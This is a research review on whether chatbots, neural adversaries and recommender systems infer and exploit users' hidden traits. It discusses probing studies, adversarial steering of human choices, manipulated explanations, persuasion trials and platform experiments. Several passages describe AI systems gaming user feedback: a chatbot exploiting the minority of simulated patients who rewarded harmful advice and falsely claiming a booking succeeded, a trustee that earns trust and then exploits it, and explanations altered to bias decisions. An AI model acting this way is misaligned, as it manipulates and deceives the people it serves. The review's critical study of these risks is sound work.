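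Language models seem to infer less about users from real conversations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), a language model guessing users' age groups from real chats scored 50.5, while always guessing the largest group scored 52.8. The model did better on gender, scoring 58.6 against 49.8 for the largest-group rule. Probes inside two smaller models beat both random guessing and the largest-group rule, but only in some of the later layers.

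A high score may also show only that the answer was obvious from the words. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a floor, which is what simple features of the input can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A probe score of 0.6 with a ceiling of 0.9 means the model has recovered a quarter of the possible gain if the floor is 0.5, but more than 60 per cent if the floor is 0.1. Garg re-examined four influential probing claims, including the one about users' demographics, and found that the text itself largely explains some of them.

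This matters more for the claim that a model infers something hidden about its users than for the claim that it exploits them, since a model can exploit a weakness that is obvious from the text just as well as one it had to infer. None of these studies probed for susceptibility, and Williams and colleagues did not probe their trained chatbots. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has begun tracing how a remark such as "I hit the gym regularly" leads a model to assume a user's gender or occupation. Similar tracing could show which cues the therapist chatbot relies on.

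### From chatbots to feeds

The clearest reason to discount the 2 per cent result for recommenders is that they get weaker cues about which users are gameable. Suppose an encouraging reply gains one point with a gameable user and loses one with anyone else. The reply has a positive expected score only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the evidence has to multiply them by 49. One line in a chatbot's notes can do that, but in the earlier example of susceptible and steady users, a recommender would need about 170 posts that follow a provocative one.

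A feed may need less certainty, though. Telling people to take drugs would lose most users' goodwill, while showing a slightly provocative video to the wrong user does little harm. If the loss is a tenth of the gain, showing the video is worthwhile on average once the probability passes 9 per cent, which takes about 70 such posts.

The simulated feedback was also unusually clean. The researchers used the average rating a simulated user would give, which removes much of the randomness from each rating, and trained on the best and worst conversations. Real clicks are much noisier, so a recommender would need far more data to learn the same rule, though large platforms have that much data.

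A language model can also write new text to influence a user, while most recommenders choose from existing items. A video feed therefore couldn't reproduce some of the behaviour in the experiment, such as falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded. The difference matters less for the therapy result, because the chatbot mainly had to choose between encouraging and discouraging a habit. A feed can make a similar choice between a video of gambling tips and one about giving up gambling, provided that suitable videos exist, as they often will in a catalogue of millions.

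Language models also start with a great deal of knowledge about people, whereas a recommender that learns only from clicks has to discover which videos encourage a gambler. But the experiment with colours showed that it doesn't need to understand the cue. Its task is also easier because, unlike Llama, it has no safety training to overcome.

Other features of the experiment apply well to recommenders. The targeting required no long-term planning, so the instability of long-horizon training does not prevent it. Like the chatbot, recommenders learn from their users' responses in repeated rounds. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a deployed video recommender trained by reinforcement learning on user feedback, which increased watch time by 0.6 per cent. According to the report, real feedback reduces the risk of a system exploiting errors in a reward model. This is plausible, but in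 the therapy experiment the chatbot exploited the users who gave the feedback.

The researchers instructed some of the simulated users to reward harmful advice, so the experiment is limited evidence about real people, whether they use a chatbot or a feed. If a small minority of real users does reward such advice, an audit could easily miss them. A random sample of 100 users has a 13 per cent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population.

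## Experiments that steer or target real people

Most of the users in the last two sections were programs whose responses researchers had largely decided in advance. The experiments in this section use real people. Some test whether an algorithm that has learned how people choose can steer new people towards a target. Others test whether a message is more persuasive when its sender knows something about the reader.

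### Placing rewards where they count

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used a simple game. On each of 100 trials, a participant clicked on one of two squares and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. One square was secretly the target. Before every click, a program set whether each square would pay out. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game, so it couldn't make the target the better option.

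The program combined two neural networks. The first, a recurrent network, learned to imitate people from the records of 484 earlier players, whose rewards had not come from an adversary. After each click, it took in the player's choice and the result, updated ten internal numbers, and output the probability that the player would pick each square next. Those ten numbers worked like a small user embedding.

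The second network, called the adversary, reads the internal numbers and places the rewards. It was trained with deep Q-learning and earned a point whenever the imitation player chose the target. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run with people.

Dezfouli and colleagues then tested the adversary on 157 new participants, who chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for the imitation player. They suggest that the new participants may have differed from the original 484. They also warn that an adversary can push people into situations absent from the training records, where the imitation may be poor.

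In simulated games, the adversary typically began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other square's rewards unnoticed by placing them on trials when the player was unlikely to click that square. Some players kept switching between the squares. After trying the other square and winning nothing, they tended to return to the target on the next trial, and the adversary placed a reward on the other square on that trial.

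The adversary used information about the individual, but only their clicks from the past few minutes, with no questionnaire or profile. The researchers also set the goal explicitly, choosing the target and rewarding the network for steering people towards it.

### Earning trust and spending it

The second game came closer to implicit exploitation. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the trustee decided how much to send back. Participants earned a cent for every unit they ended up with. They tended to invest more after a generous repayment, as the researchers had seen when 232 people played against a trustee that repaid at random.

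The researchers again built an imitation player from those games. It needed only three internal numbers, according to the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues. They trained one trustee to keep as much money as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal. The first trustee then played against 209 people, and the second against 155.

The profit-making trustee earned significantly more than the random one. It started with high repayments, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it might return up to 75 per cent to encourage a larger investment next time. The fair trustee produced a smaller gap in earnings than the other two. It also steered participants, repaying generously at first so that they would invest enough for an equal split to be possible. When a participant invests 10 units and the trustee returns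 a third of the resulting 30, both finish the round with 20, but an investment below 5 leaves a gap whatever the trustee does.

The profit-making trustee's reward was the money it kept, and nobody had told it to win people's trust and then exploit it. It would also fail the counterfactual test that Kasirzadeh and Evans use, because if repayments had no effect on later investments, the most profitable policy would be to return nothing from the first round on. Its strategy resembles the one in their simulation, but it worked on real people. Failing the test doesn't necessarily mean harm, since a human trustee might well play the same way.

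### More errors without watching anyone

In the third task, participants pressed the space bar when they saw one shape and held back when they saw another. Of the 350 trials, 90% called for a press, which makes it hard to hold back on the rest. The adversary could only change the order of the trials. Unlike the other two adversaries, it received no information about the participant, so it could not adapt to their mistakes.

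The adversary still raised the average number of errors among 139 people from 9.5 to 11.7, or by 23 per cent. It had learned from 770 others that people make more mistakes as the task goes on, so it moved more of the "hold back" trials towards the end. It didn't put them all there, because participants would then have needed to stay alert for only a short time.

Dezfouli and colleagues included only people who made fewer than 32 errors. If the adversary drove some participants past that limit, those people were left out of the analysis, and the true effect was larger than 2.2 errors. The other two experiments excluded nobody.

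### A model of the wrong kind of learner

The researchers also tested how well an adversary could steer an opponent it wasn't trained on. They trained a second adversary against Q-learning programs and then swapped the opponents in simulation. The adversary built for humans got a Q-learner to choose the target 55.2 per cent of the time, compared with 73.8 per cent for the adversary trained on Q-learners. The adversary built for Q-learners got the imitation human to choose the target 58.1 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for the adversary trained on that model. An indifferent player would choose the target 50 per cent of the time, so the mismatch removed more than two-thirds of the steering in both cases.

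These figures measure the loss from using a wrong model of how people in general learn, not the loss from misjudging one individual, because a single imitation network represented all 484 players. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, an imperfect model of the users lowered engagement without protecting anyone's preferences. Errors are more damaging in the squares game, perhaps because a reward placed on the wrong trial teaches the player to prefer the other square.

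### A contest to steer choices

Dezfouli and colleagues took the squares game from a contest that Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). Teams had to allocate 25 rewards to each option so that as many people as possible preferred the target. They could use a mathematical model of learning or psychological rules of thumb. In one of the two tracks, teams fixed all the rewards in advance, and every participant got the same sequence. In the other, a program chose the next rewards based on each participant's clicks.

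There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed sequences. Dan and Loewenstein illustrated the problem with a simulated Q-learner. A rule of thumb that put the target's rewards first and the other option's last led it to choose the target 55 per cent of the time. A fixed sequence designed with full knowledge of the Q-learning model reached 64 per cent, and an adaptive program reached 70. When they designed the rewards for a different model of human learning, the fixed sequence reached 53 per cent and the adaptive program 52. Adapting to the individual therefore did not help when the program used the wrong model to interpret the individual's clicks.

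The contest then tested the entries on 3,521 people. Accounts of the outcome differ. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concludes that quantitative models were the most successful approach. Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the winner, a schedule based on CATIE, did significantly better than entries based on Q-learning or intuition. CATIE is a model that combines average past rewards with trends, inertia and exploration.

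But an adaptive entry based on a psychological hunch did better than all the others. Its 262 participants chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time, according to *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025). This result and the account of the CATIE schedule's win can both be true only if the schedule won among the fixed sequences. Even there, the same team's best fixed sequence, also built on intuition, reached about 64 per cent and did not differ significantly from the winner, according to *Behind RaCaS*.

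The adaptive program was based on a guess that people like patterns. It rewarded every second click on the target, then every third, and so on up to every fifth, before shortening the intervals again. If the participant tried the other option, the pattern stopped and resumed only after the participant returned to the target. The program assigned most of the other option's rewards to trials when the participant was following the pattern, and any that remained to the final trials.

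The steering left participants with about 25 rewards each, no more than they would have won by clicking at random. Those with the weakest preference for either side won 28 on average, while the rest won 24.6. The program led some people to believe, falsely, that the target option was more rewarding. It never showed them a false result, and their conclusion was sensible because the other option had rewarded them less often when they tried it.

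The gap between the two tracks is the most useful number for the question of hidden mental states. A fixed sequence, which used no information about the individual, moved choices about 14 points above an even split, and the best adaptive program moved them nearly 20. Roughly 70 per cent of the steering therefore required only knowledge of how people generally behave. The gap may still overstate the value of individual information, since the adaptive program also relied on a different idea.

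The winning program also did as well as the neural adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues, which reached 70 per cent on similar participants. The winning program had no learned model of any participant. It followed one handwritten rule and reacted to the latest clicks, so a lack of sophisticated inference was evidently not what limited performance in this game.

### Explanations built to mislead

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) asked participants to decide whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was politically biased, or whether it was toxic. An AI system gave them a recommendation and an explanation that listed how much each feature, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the recommendation.

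The researchers first collected decisions from between 42 and 80 people per task and trained a small neural network to predict them from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. The network predicted between 65 and 79 per cent of decisions correctly. The researchers then adjusted the numbers in the explanation, step by step, until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The altered explanation still had to support the AI's recommendation overall, and the recommendation did not change.

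The goal in the income task was to make people judge that men earned more than $50,000 and women less. The goal in the reoffending task was to make them expect black defendants to reoffend and white defendants not to. In each task, 65 to 92 new participants saw the altered explanations, while others saw explanations from two standard methods.

The altered explanations made decisions less fair. In the income and reoffending tasks, they widened the gap between the groups in false positives, such as wrongly predicting that a person would reoffend. In the political bias task, they widened the gap in false negatives. The result for toxic texts was only marginally significant. Li and Yin also used the method to get people to follow the AI when it was probably right and overrule it when it was probably wrong, which raised accuracy in three of the four tasks.

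Participants rated the misleading explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones. This suggests that they didn't notice anything odd, although the ratings didn't directly test whether they suspected tampering. In a related study, *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, an algorithm's open recommendation swayed political choices and a covert method swayed choices of whom to date.

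Li and Yin's network pooled everyone's decisions, and their method did not adapt to individual participants, so two people looking at the same case would have received the same misleading explanation. A rather inaccurate model built from a few dozen people's decisions was enough to influence strangers.

### Does a personality profile make advertisements work better?

Since so much steering works without a profile, the next question is how much a profile adds. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes Facebook advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook let advertisers select people by their Likes, which predict personality to some degree, but not by personality itself. Using a database that combined Likes with questionnaire scores, the researchers found, for example, that fans of the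 television series *Stargate* tended to be introverted. For each trait, they chose ten Likes that indicated a high score and ten that indicated a low one.

The first campaign advertised a British beauty shop to women. It had one set of advertisements for extraverts and another for introverts, and it showed both sets to each audience. Women who saw the set that matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something, but no more likely to click. The second campaign promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness, the preference for novelty over convention. Matching the advertisements to people's presumed openness raised clicks by a factor of 1.38 and installations by a factor of 1.31.

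Those ratios compare matching advertisements with mismatched ones. An advertiser's realistic alternative is to show everyone whichever single advertisement works best, and the published counts are detailed enough to make that comparison. The table shows purchases or installations per million people reached:

| Campaign and audience | Matching advertisement | Mismatched advertisement |
|---|---|---|
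| Beauty shop, introverts | 159 | 81 |
| Beauty shop, extraverts | 144 | 114 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 9,555 | 4,145 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 4,782 | 5,367 |

If both audiences are the same size, matching advertisements to personality in the beauty campaign brings about 151 purchases per million, compared with 136 from showing everyone the introvert advertisement. The gain from matching is then 11 per cent instead of 54. It comes entirely from the extraverts, who made 117 purchases after seeing the extravert advertisement and 90 after seeing the introvert one, a difference that chance would produce about one time in ten. In the crossword campaign the gain disappears. Among people low in openness, the advertisement designed for them got more than twice as many installations as the other one, and it also did slightly better among people high in openness. With audiences of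 equal size, showing it to everyone would have brought 4 per cent more installations than matching.

The third campaign targeted fans of certain mobile games, who were introverted on average. A message written for introverts ("Phew! Hard day?") got 1.15 times as many installations as the company's usual one. Without an extraverted audience for comparison, the campaign can't show whether the message did better because it matched the audience's personality or because it had more general appeal. Matz and colleagues point to further analyses suggesting that general appeal was not the whole explanation.

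They also argue that their results are conservative, because they classified each person by a single Like, whereas a platform could use the person's whole history. It is reasonable to expect the whole history to give a more accurate profile, but that doesn't show that a better profile would have changed which advertisement worked best for each person.

### Who saw which advertisement

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection in a 2018 letter, *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*. The experimenters had chosen the audiences, but Facebook's software decided which members of each audience saw the advertisement. That software favours people who seem likely to respond. The people who saw the matching advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw the other one, even within the same audience.

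The resulting error could be large. Suppose puzzle enthusiasts install a crossword app 3 per cent of the time whichever advertisement they see, while everybody else installs it 0.3 per cent of the time. If enthusiasts make up 10 per cent of the people who see one advertisement and 25 per cent of those who see the other, the installation rates will be 0.57 and 0.98 per cent. The second advertisement would appear to work 1.7 times as well, although the two are equally effective.

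Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. Unequal delivery alone would not be enough, because it would have to favour the matching advertisement in each audience. Delivery was unequal in the audience low in openness, where one advertisement reached 18,210 people and the other 8,926. The estimates held up after adjusting for age and, in the crossword campaign, for gender. But the people shown each advertisement could still have differed in other ways, such as how much they liked puzzles, and the study cannot settle the matter because it did not randomly assign individual users to advertisements.

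The problem also affects the testing tools that platforms offer to advertisers. *The A-B Test Deception* argues that these tools assign advertisements at random but then let the targeting software deliver each one to a different mix of users, so a comparison between them partly reflects who was reached. This objection weakens the evidence that personality matching works, but it also raises the possibility that a system trained on behaviour was already finding the responsive people by itself.

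In a separate criticism, Sharp and colleagues argued from the original figures that psychological targeting is ineffective. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) maintained in *Reply to Sharp et al* that the effects were robust.

### Political messages and language models

Later experiments avoided the delivery problem by showing messages directly to participants. In one study in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants rated iPhone advertisements that an AI model had written for people with particular personality traits. Extraverted participants rated the advertisement for extraverts more highly, and the price participants said they would pay rose by $33 for each standard deviation of extraversion. The corresponding increase for openness was $19, which was only marginally significant. The analysis compared different people's responses to the same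 advertisement, so the advertisement's general quality cannot explain the result. However, the prices people said they would pay may differ from what they would actually pay.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* did something similar with political advertisements. Four samples of 440 to 804 people in Britain each rated how persuasive ten of them were. People found advertisements more persuasive when the advertisements matched their openness, and *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that this advantage persisted when people were warned. The researchers defend using ratings by citing a correlation of 0.41 between rated persuasiveness and measures of attitudes or intentions. This correlation is only moderate, and people can find an advertisement persuasive because they already agree with it.

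Trials that measured opinions directly have found less benefit from personal data. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested a set of messages in advance and trained a model to predict which would work best on whom. They then compared this targeting with showing everyone the single best message and with choosing messages at random, a comparison the Facebook campaigns lacked. Targeting was at least 70 per cent more persuasive on average than these alternatives when all the messages concerned the same policy. But the advantage appeared mainly for one of two policies, and using more than one personal characteristic brought no detectable improvement.

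In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote political messages for 8,587 people. Messages based on the reader's own answers about demographics and politics moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points, while messages written without that information moved it by 6.2. The difference was not statistically significant, and its margin of error is consistent with personalisation adding at most about one point on average.

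Conversation may give a model more opportunity to use personal data. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal data about its opponent, its odds of increasing the opponent's agreement were 81 per cent higher than a human debater's. Without the data, it was not clearly better than a human. This suggests that the data helped, but a statistically significant result with the data and a non-significant one without it are weak evidence that the two conditions differ.

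By contrast, a much larger set of experiments found that personalisation affected a language model's persuasiveness less than training or better instructions did. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had 76,977 people talk to 19 language models about hundreds of political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and giving it better instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive.

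As in the contest with the squares, most of the effect in the political trials comes from knowing what works on people in general. Knowing the individual adds a smaller and less reliable amount. These results don't settle the question for recommenders, for two reasons.

One difference between these experiments and a recommender is the information available about each person. Most of the profiles in the experiments contained demographic facts, political views or a personality score, and the model had to predict from these what would persuade such a person. Only Tappin and colleagues used earlier responses to the messages, and they did so for groups rather than individuals. A recommender can record how the same person responded to hundreds of similar items, which is much closer to measuring susceptibility.

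An average over everyone is also the wrong measure for some kinds of exploitation. Suppose personal data allows a system to identify the 2 per cent of people on whom a harmful message works, as in the experiment with simulated therapy patients. If the message moves those people by 20 percentage points more than an ordinary one would, the average rises by only 0.4 points. A trial with thousands of participants could easily miss that. So far, the trials have tested how to word a message for everybody, but not whom a system should single out.

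### From a hundred clicks to months of recommendations

In the experiments with squares, the algorithm decided whether a click earned a reward. A recommender can choose which video to show, but not whether somebody enjoys it. The participants also had no reason to prefer one square to the other, whereas people come to a feed with habits, friends and convictions. Getting 70 per cent of clicks on an arbitrary square is therefore weak evidence of how far a feed could move a person's politics.

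The tactic of hiding evidence carries over to feeds more easily. A feed that showed a user one creator's best videos and another's dullest would give the user a false belief about which creator was better, even if the two were equally good overall. The user would have no way to notice because they would never have seen the missing videos. The feed would not need to estimate the user's mental state, and this could happen by accident if an early click led it to search more thoroughly for good videos by the first creator.

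Small effects can also add up over repeated exposures, depending on how quickly they fade. Most of the advertising studies recorded a rating, a click or a purchase soon after a single exposure. If one item a day moves someone's opinion by 0.01 points on a five-point scale, and half of each shift wears off within a day, the total never exceeds 0.02 points. If half takes 30 days to wear off, the total approaches 0.44 points. A rating taken right after the first exposure would be the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish a harmless effect from a considerable one.

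App users who feel cheated can also leave for good. Participants who are paid to finish 100 trials or ten rounds mostly stay to the end, and the investor in the trust game could stop investing but could not switch to another trustee. Because a feed has no known last round, the risk of losing users would make it less worthwhile for a system with a long horizon to exploit them as bluntly as the trustee did in the last round.

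A long deployment, however, gives a system time to correct its mistakes. Dezfouli and colleagues built their model of people once and never updated it, and the mismatch test shows how much a wrong model can weaken steering. If a first attempt at steering fails, they propose adding the new responses to the data, retraining the model and trying again until people behave as intended, which they conjecture will often work. A platform that regularly retrains its recommender on the responses to its own recommendations follows much the same procedure, with engagement as the target.

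## Evidence from deployed platforms

Large platforms experiment on far more people than any laboratory can recruit. After a workshop with experts from 15 companies and four universities, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. These experiments usually measure clicks, time spent and return visits, so they detect a change in what people feel or believe only if it alters their behaviour. Clinical researchers measure participants' mental states separately from their behaviour, but they work outside the platforms and cannot vary the feed. Few studies therefore combine the best experiments with the best measurements of mental states.

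### Slow changes in how people respond

Google's work on search advertisements comes closest to separating changes in users from changes in what they see. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether the advertisements people had already seen affected their willingness to click on new ones. An ordinary experiment cannot answer this, since a group shown more advertisements will click more simply by having more to click on, and this immediate effect can hide a small change in attitude.

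In the experiment, one group of browsers gets the usual advertisements for about three months while another gets a different treatment, such as more advertisements. Both groups then get the same treatment. If, for example, the first group now clicks on 3.0 per cent of advertisements and the second on 2.7 per cent, the current advertisements can't explain the difference, so it must come from what the groups saw earlier.

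This method produces results only after the three months end. To track the change as it happened, Google also drew a new comparison group every day. The browsers in this group received the altered advertisements for that day only and had almost always received the usual ones before. Both groups therefore saw the same kind of advertisements that day but differed in what they had seen previously.

Across ten changes to the system, people's willingness to click rose or fell depending on the quality of the advertisements they had been getting. It approached its new level along a curve of roughly this form, with the same rate δ for all ten:

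$$E(t) = E_\infty\left(1 - e^{-\delta t}\right)$$

Here *E*(*t*) is the effect after time *t* and *E*<sub>∞</sub> is the effect once people have fully adjusted. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that the relevance of the earlier advertisements and the quality of the pages they linked to drove this effect.

Google recorded only clicks and didn't ask users what they thought. Users may have come to believe that the advertisements were useless, or they may have stopped noticing them out of habit. Some of the effect could also come from bad advertisements driving away the users who used to click on them, which would lower the click rate even if the remaining users hadn't changed. Hohnhold and colleagues think this kind of bias is unlikely, because the quality of the advertisements predicted the size of the effect and other checks came out as expected. But quality would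 also predict who leaves in annoyance, so its link to the size of the effect doesn't by itself rule out the bias.

All these measurements describe whole groups, so they show that a platform can change how people respond, but not that it can predict whose response will change most. Mladenov and colleagues point out that individuals' responses often change much less smoothly than average curves suggest, and that recommenders usually predict responses from fairly coarse user features.

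Google used what it learned to exploit people's attention less. It gave more weight to how satisfied users were after clicking when it ranked ads, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, which was good for both users and the business.

YouTube's experiment with more varied recommendations is harder to interpret. Wilhelm, Ramanathan and Gillenwater (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, tested a model that scores sets of videos instead of single ones. In the basic form of such a model, the score of a pair with qualities *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub> and similarity *s* is proportional to

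$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1 - s^2)$$

Two unrelated videos (*s* = 0) get the full score, while two near-duplicates (*s* = 0.9) get 19 per cent of it. This approach increased short-term and long-term engagement on YouTube's homepage. More people watched at least one video a day, and Sigerson and colleagues report that the effect was still growing after more than four months.

Mladenov and colleagues cite the Google and YouTube curves as evidence that the latent user state changes slowly. That is a reasonable reading of Google's advertising curve, but YouTube's curve has another possible explanation. A varied homepage gives the recommender data on how users respond to more kinds of video, so its later recommendations may improve even if users' tastes and satisfaction stay the same. Google's method of treating both groups alike at the end would only partly solve this problem, because the same personalised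 algorithm recommends different videos to groups with different histories.

### When the first weeks mislead

Most industry experiments last two weeks or less, according to a survey of 13 organisations that Sigerson and colleagues cite. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily use takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it follows the exponential curve above, a one-week test captures 15 per cent of the final effect, a two-week test 28 per cent and a three-month test 88 per cent.

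A test that captures only part of an effect usually still gets its direction right. At Netflix, researchers compared the decisions they would have made after two weeks with those they would have made after two months, and these agreed in 95 per cent of 200 experiments. Participants in the workshop thought that the published literature exaggerates how often effects reverse, because reversals make more interesting papers. But they named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions, and these bear most directly on exploitation:

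| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook stopped penalising low-quality content for some users | More activity after one month, with impressions up about 0.4% | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

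In the first of these experiments, the largest effects came from removing the penalties on clickbait and on pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. If Facebook had judged the change by activity after a month, the results would have favoured removing the penalty on clickbait.

Two effects that act at different speeds are enough to produce such a reversal. Suppose clickbait immediately raises activity by 1 per cent, while growing disappointment eventually lowers it by 2 per cent, with half of that drop occurring in the first month. A two-week test would show a gain of about 0.4 per cent. The gain would disappear after a month, and activity would eventually be 1 per cent lower than without clickbait.

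The platforms assigned users to these changes at random, so the changes caused the later behaviour. Their effect on users' mental states is less clear. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people put more effort into refining their searches but came back less and less often. The researchers said these users had "gradually lost confidence". That interpretation is plausible, but search logs don't measure confidence, and users may also have returned less often because they had found a better search engine.

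The workshop participants also mentioned games that press players to spend heavily, which raises revenue at first but lowers it once players leave. Longer tests would tend to rule out such a design, but not one that makes people miserable while they keep playing and paying.

### Reinforcement learning in live systems

A learner can optimise for slow effects only if its horizon is long enough to include them. The best-documented live system has a horizon much too short for that. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes this system, which YouTube had tested on live traffic by 2019. It used a recurrent network to summarise each user's watch history and nominated candidate videos from a catalogue of millions. A separate model selected which candidates the user saw.

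The system learned from the logs of earlier recommenders. To correct for which videos those recommenders tended to choose, it gave more weight to a logged response when the new policy was more likely than the old ones to choose that video. The correction nearly tripled nominations of videos outside the historically dominant ranks.

A further change took into account that users see several videos at once. If the system draws *K* candidates and each draw has probability π of picking a certain video, the video appears at least once with probability

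$$1 - (1 - \pi)^K$$

YouTube used a *K* of 16, so a video with a probability of about 4 per cent per draw had an even chance of appearing. Raising a favoured video's probability from 50 to 90 per cent per draw would barely change its chance of appearing, so the system learned to spread probability over more videos. This increased watch time by 0.85 per cent, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16 per cent.

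The reward counted watch time over the next 4 to 10 hours. If recommendations affect people as slowly as ranking changes affect daily use, only about 1 per cent of their eventual effect appears within ten hours. Rawat also points out that the researchers never tested whether planning ahead contributed to the gain. Choosing better candidate videos could explain the whole gain, without any change in the viewers.

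Some systems plan over days, but the documented ones do not plan for a user. The first row of this table is the YouTube system, and the horizons in the other two follow from the discount factors that Rawat reports:

| System | What its state describes | Horizon | Reported live gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's video nominations | A viewer's watch history | 4 to 10 hours | 0.85% more watch time |
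| Taobao's ranking of new products | A product's exposure and sales so far | About 2 days on average | 18% higher sales by value for new products |
| Meta's bidding for advertisers | An advertising campaign and its budget | About 3.5 days on average | 0.17% on the main performance measure |

Facebook's notification system plans ahead for each user. It decides whether to send or drop each notification, using a reward that combines the user's later activity and interactions with a penalty for sending. It replaced a system that predicted immediate responses, and it raised both activity and what Facebook calls meaningful interactions.

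Before training such a system, Facebook's software checks whether the problem needs reinforcement learning by looking for a feature of the state that both responds to the system's action and predicts the reward. If there is none, a simpler method is enough. This test is close to the chain of arrows that Everitt and colleagues require for an instrumental control incentive, so it selects problems where the incentive could exist. However, a feature can pass the test without being anything in the user's mind, such as the number of notifications already sent today.

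A recommender described as using reinforcement learning may not optimise for long-term reward. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* that two deployed systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, learn to match the platform's existing ranking model rather than to maximise long-term reward. *RecoMind* reports significant engagement gains on a video streaming platform, but within a single session.

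Matveev and colleagues trained their own music recommender to maximise likes and listening over a session, with a discount factor of 0.9. They also built a model of listeners' responses, which lets the recommender simulate what would happen after each possible track before choosing one. Such a system could in principle plan how to influence someone, but they tested it only on recorded data, and its horizon averages ten tracks.

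Designers can also build longer-term goals into a system that doesn't plan ahead. Netflix's *GenRec* (2026) gives each recorded action a weight that depends partly on how strongly such actions correlate with long-term outcomes. Netflix's engineers prefer this to full reinforcement learning because it is easier to deploy and maintain. One of their aims is to avoid recommending too much binge-watching.

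A recommender system trained on correlations may encourage the wrong behavior. People who watch late into the night may keep their subscriptions because they have a lot of free time, or because they find it hard to stop. Either way, late-night viewing would predict that people stay subscribed, and a system trained on that correlation would encourage late-night viewing. Sigerson and colleagues expect this kind of confounding on platforms, citing a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora in which estimates from observational data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

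The choice of reward matters at least as much as the horizon. Pinterest uses reinforcement learning to tune its ad ranking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) reports that a version rewarded only for estimated revenue clearly raised revenue but generally lowered engagement. The standard version is also rewarded for estimated value to the user, which it calculates from predicted behaviour, so users' satisfaction counts only to the extent that it shows in their behaviour.

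At least one large platform explicitly estimates something hidden about its users. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) describes a YouTube system that starts with probabilities for what a visitor might want and revises them as it fills each position on the page, so that the page covers several possible intentions rather than only the most likely one. Daily active users increased in live tests. The system estimates what the visitor came to do, which is closer to a passing interest than to a mood, a belief or a susceptibility.

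### The feeds of people with eating disorders

Unlike the platforms' own experiments, studies of eating disorders include an independent measure of users' mental health. Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, about three-quarters of whom had anorexia, and 49 healthy people.

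*How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders* quotes results showing that, compared with the healthy group's feeds, the patients' feeds delivered 146 per cent more videos about appearance, 142 per cent more about exercise and 335 per cent more about dieting. They also delivered 4,343 per cent more "toxic" videos, which promote eating disorders. The bias was stronger for people with more severe symptoms.

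An increase of 4,343 per cent means that patients received about 44 times as many harmful videos as healthy participants, but such videos are rare even in patients' feeds. In a later study by the same group, they made up 1.2 per cent of the videos that patients received. If the share was similar in the earlier study, about one in 3,700 of the healthy participants' videos would have been harmful. For the patients, 1.2 per cent could still mean dozens of harmful videos a month.

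The comparison shows that TikTok's feed differs greatly between the two groups, and the diagnoses do not depend on TikTok's data. But it doesn't show whether the feed is responding to users' interests or changing the users. Someone with anorexia may search for dieting videos or watch them longer, and the feed may respond by showing more of them. The videos may also make the illness worse. Either process, or both together, could produce the difference between the groups and the link with severity.

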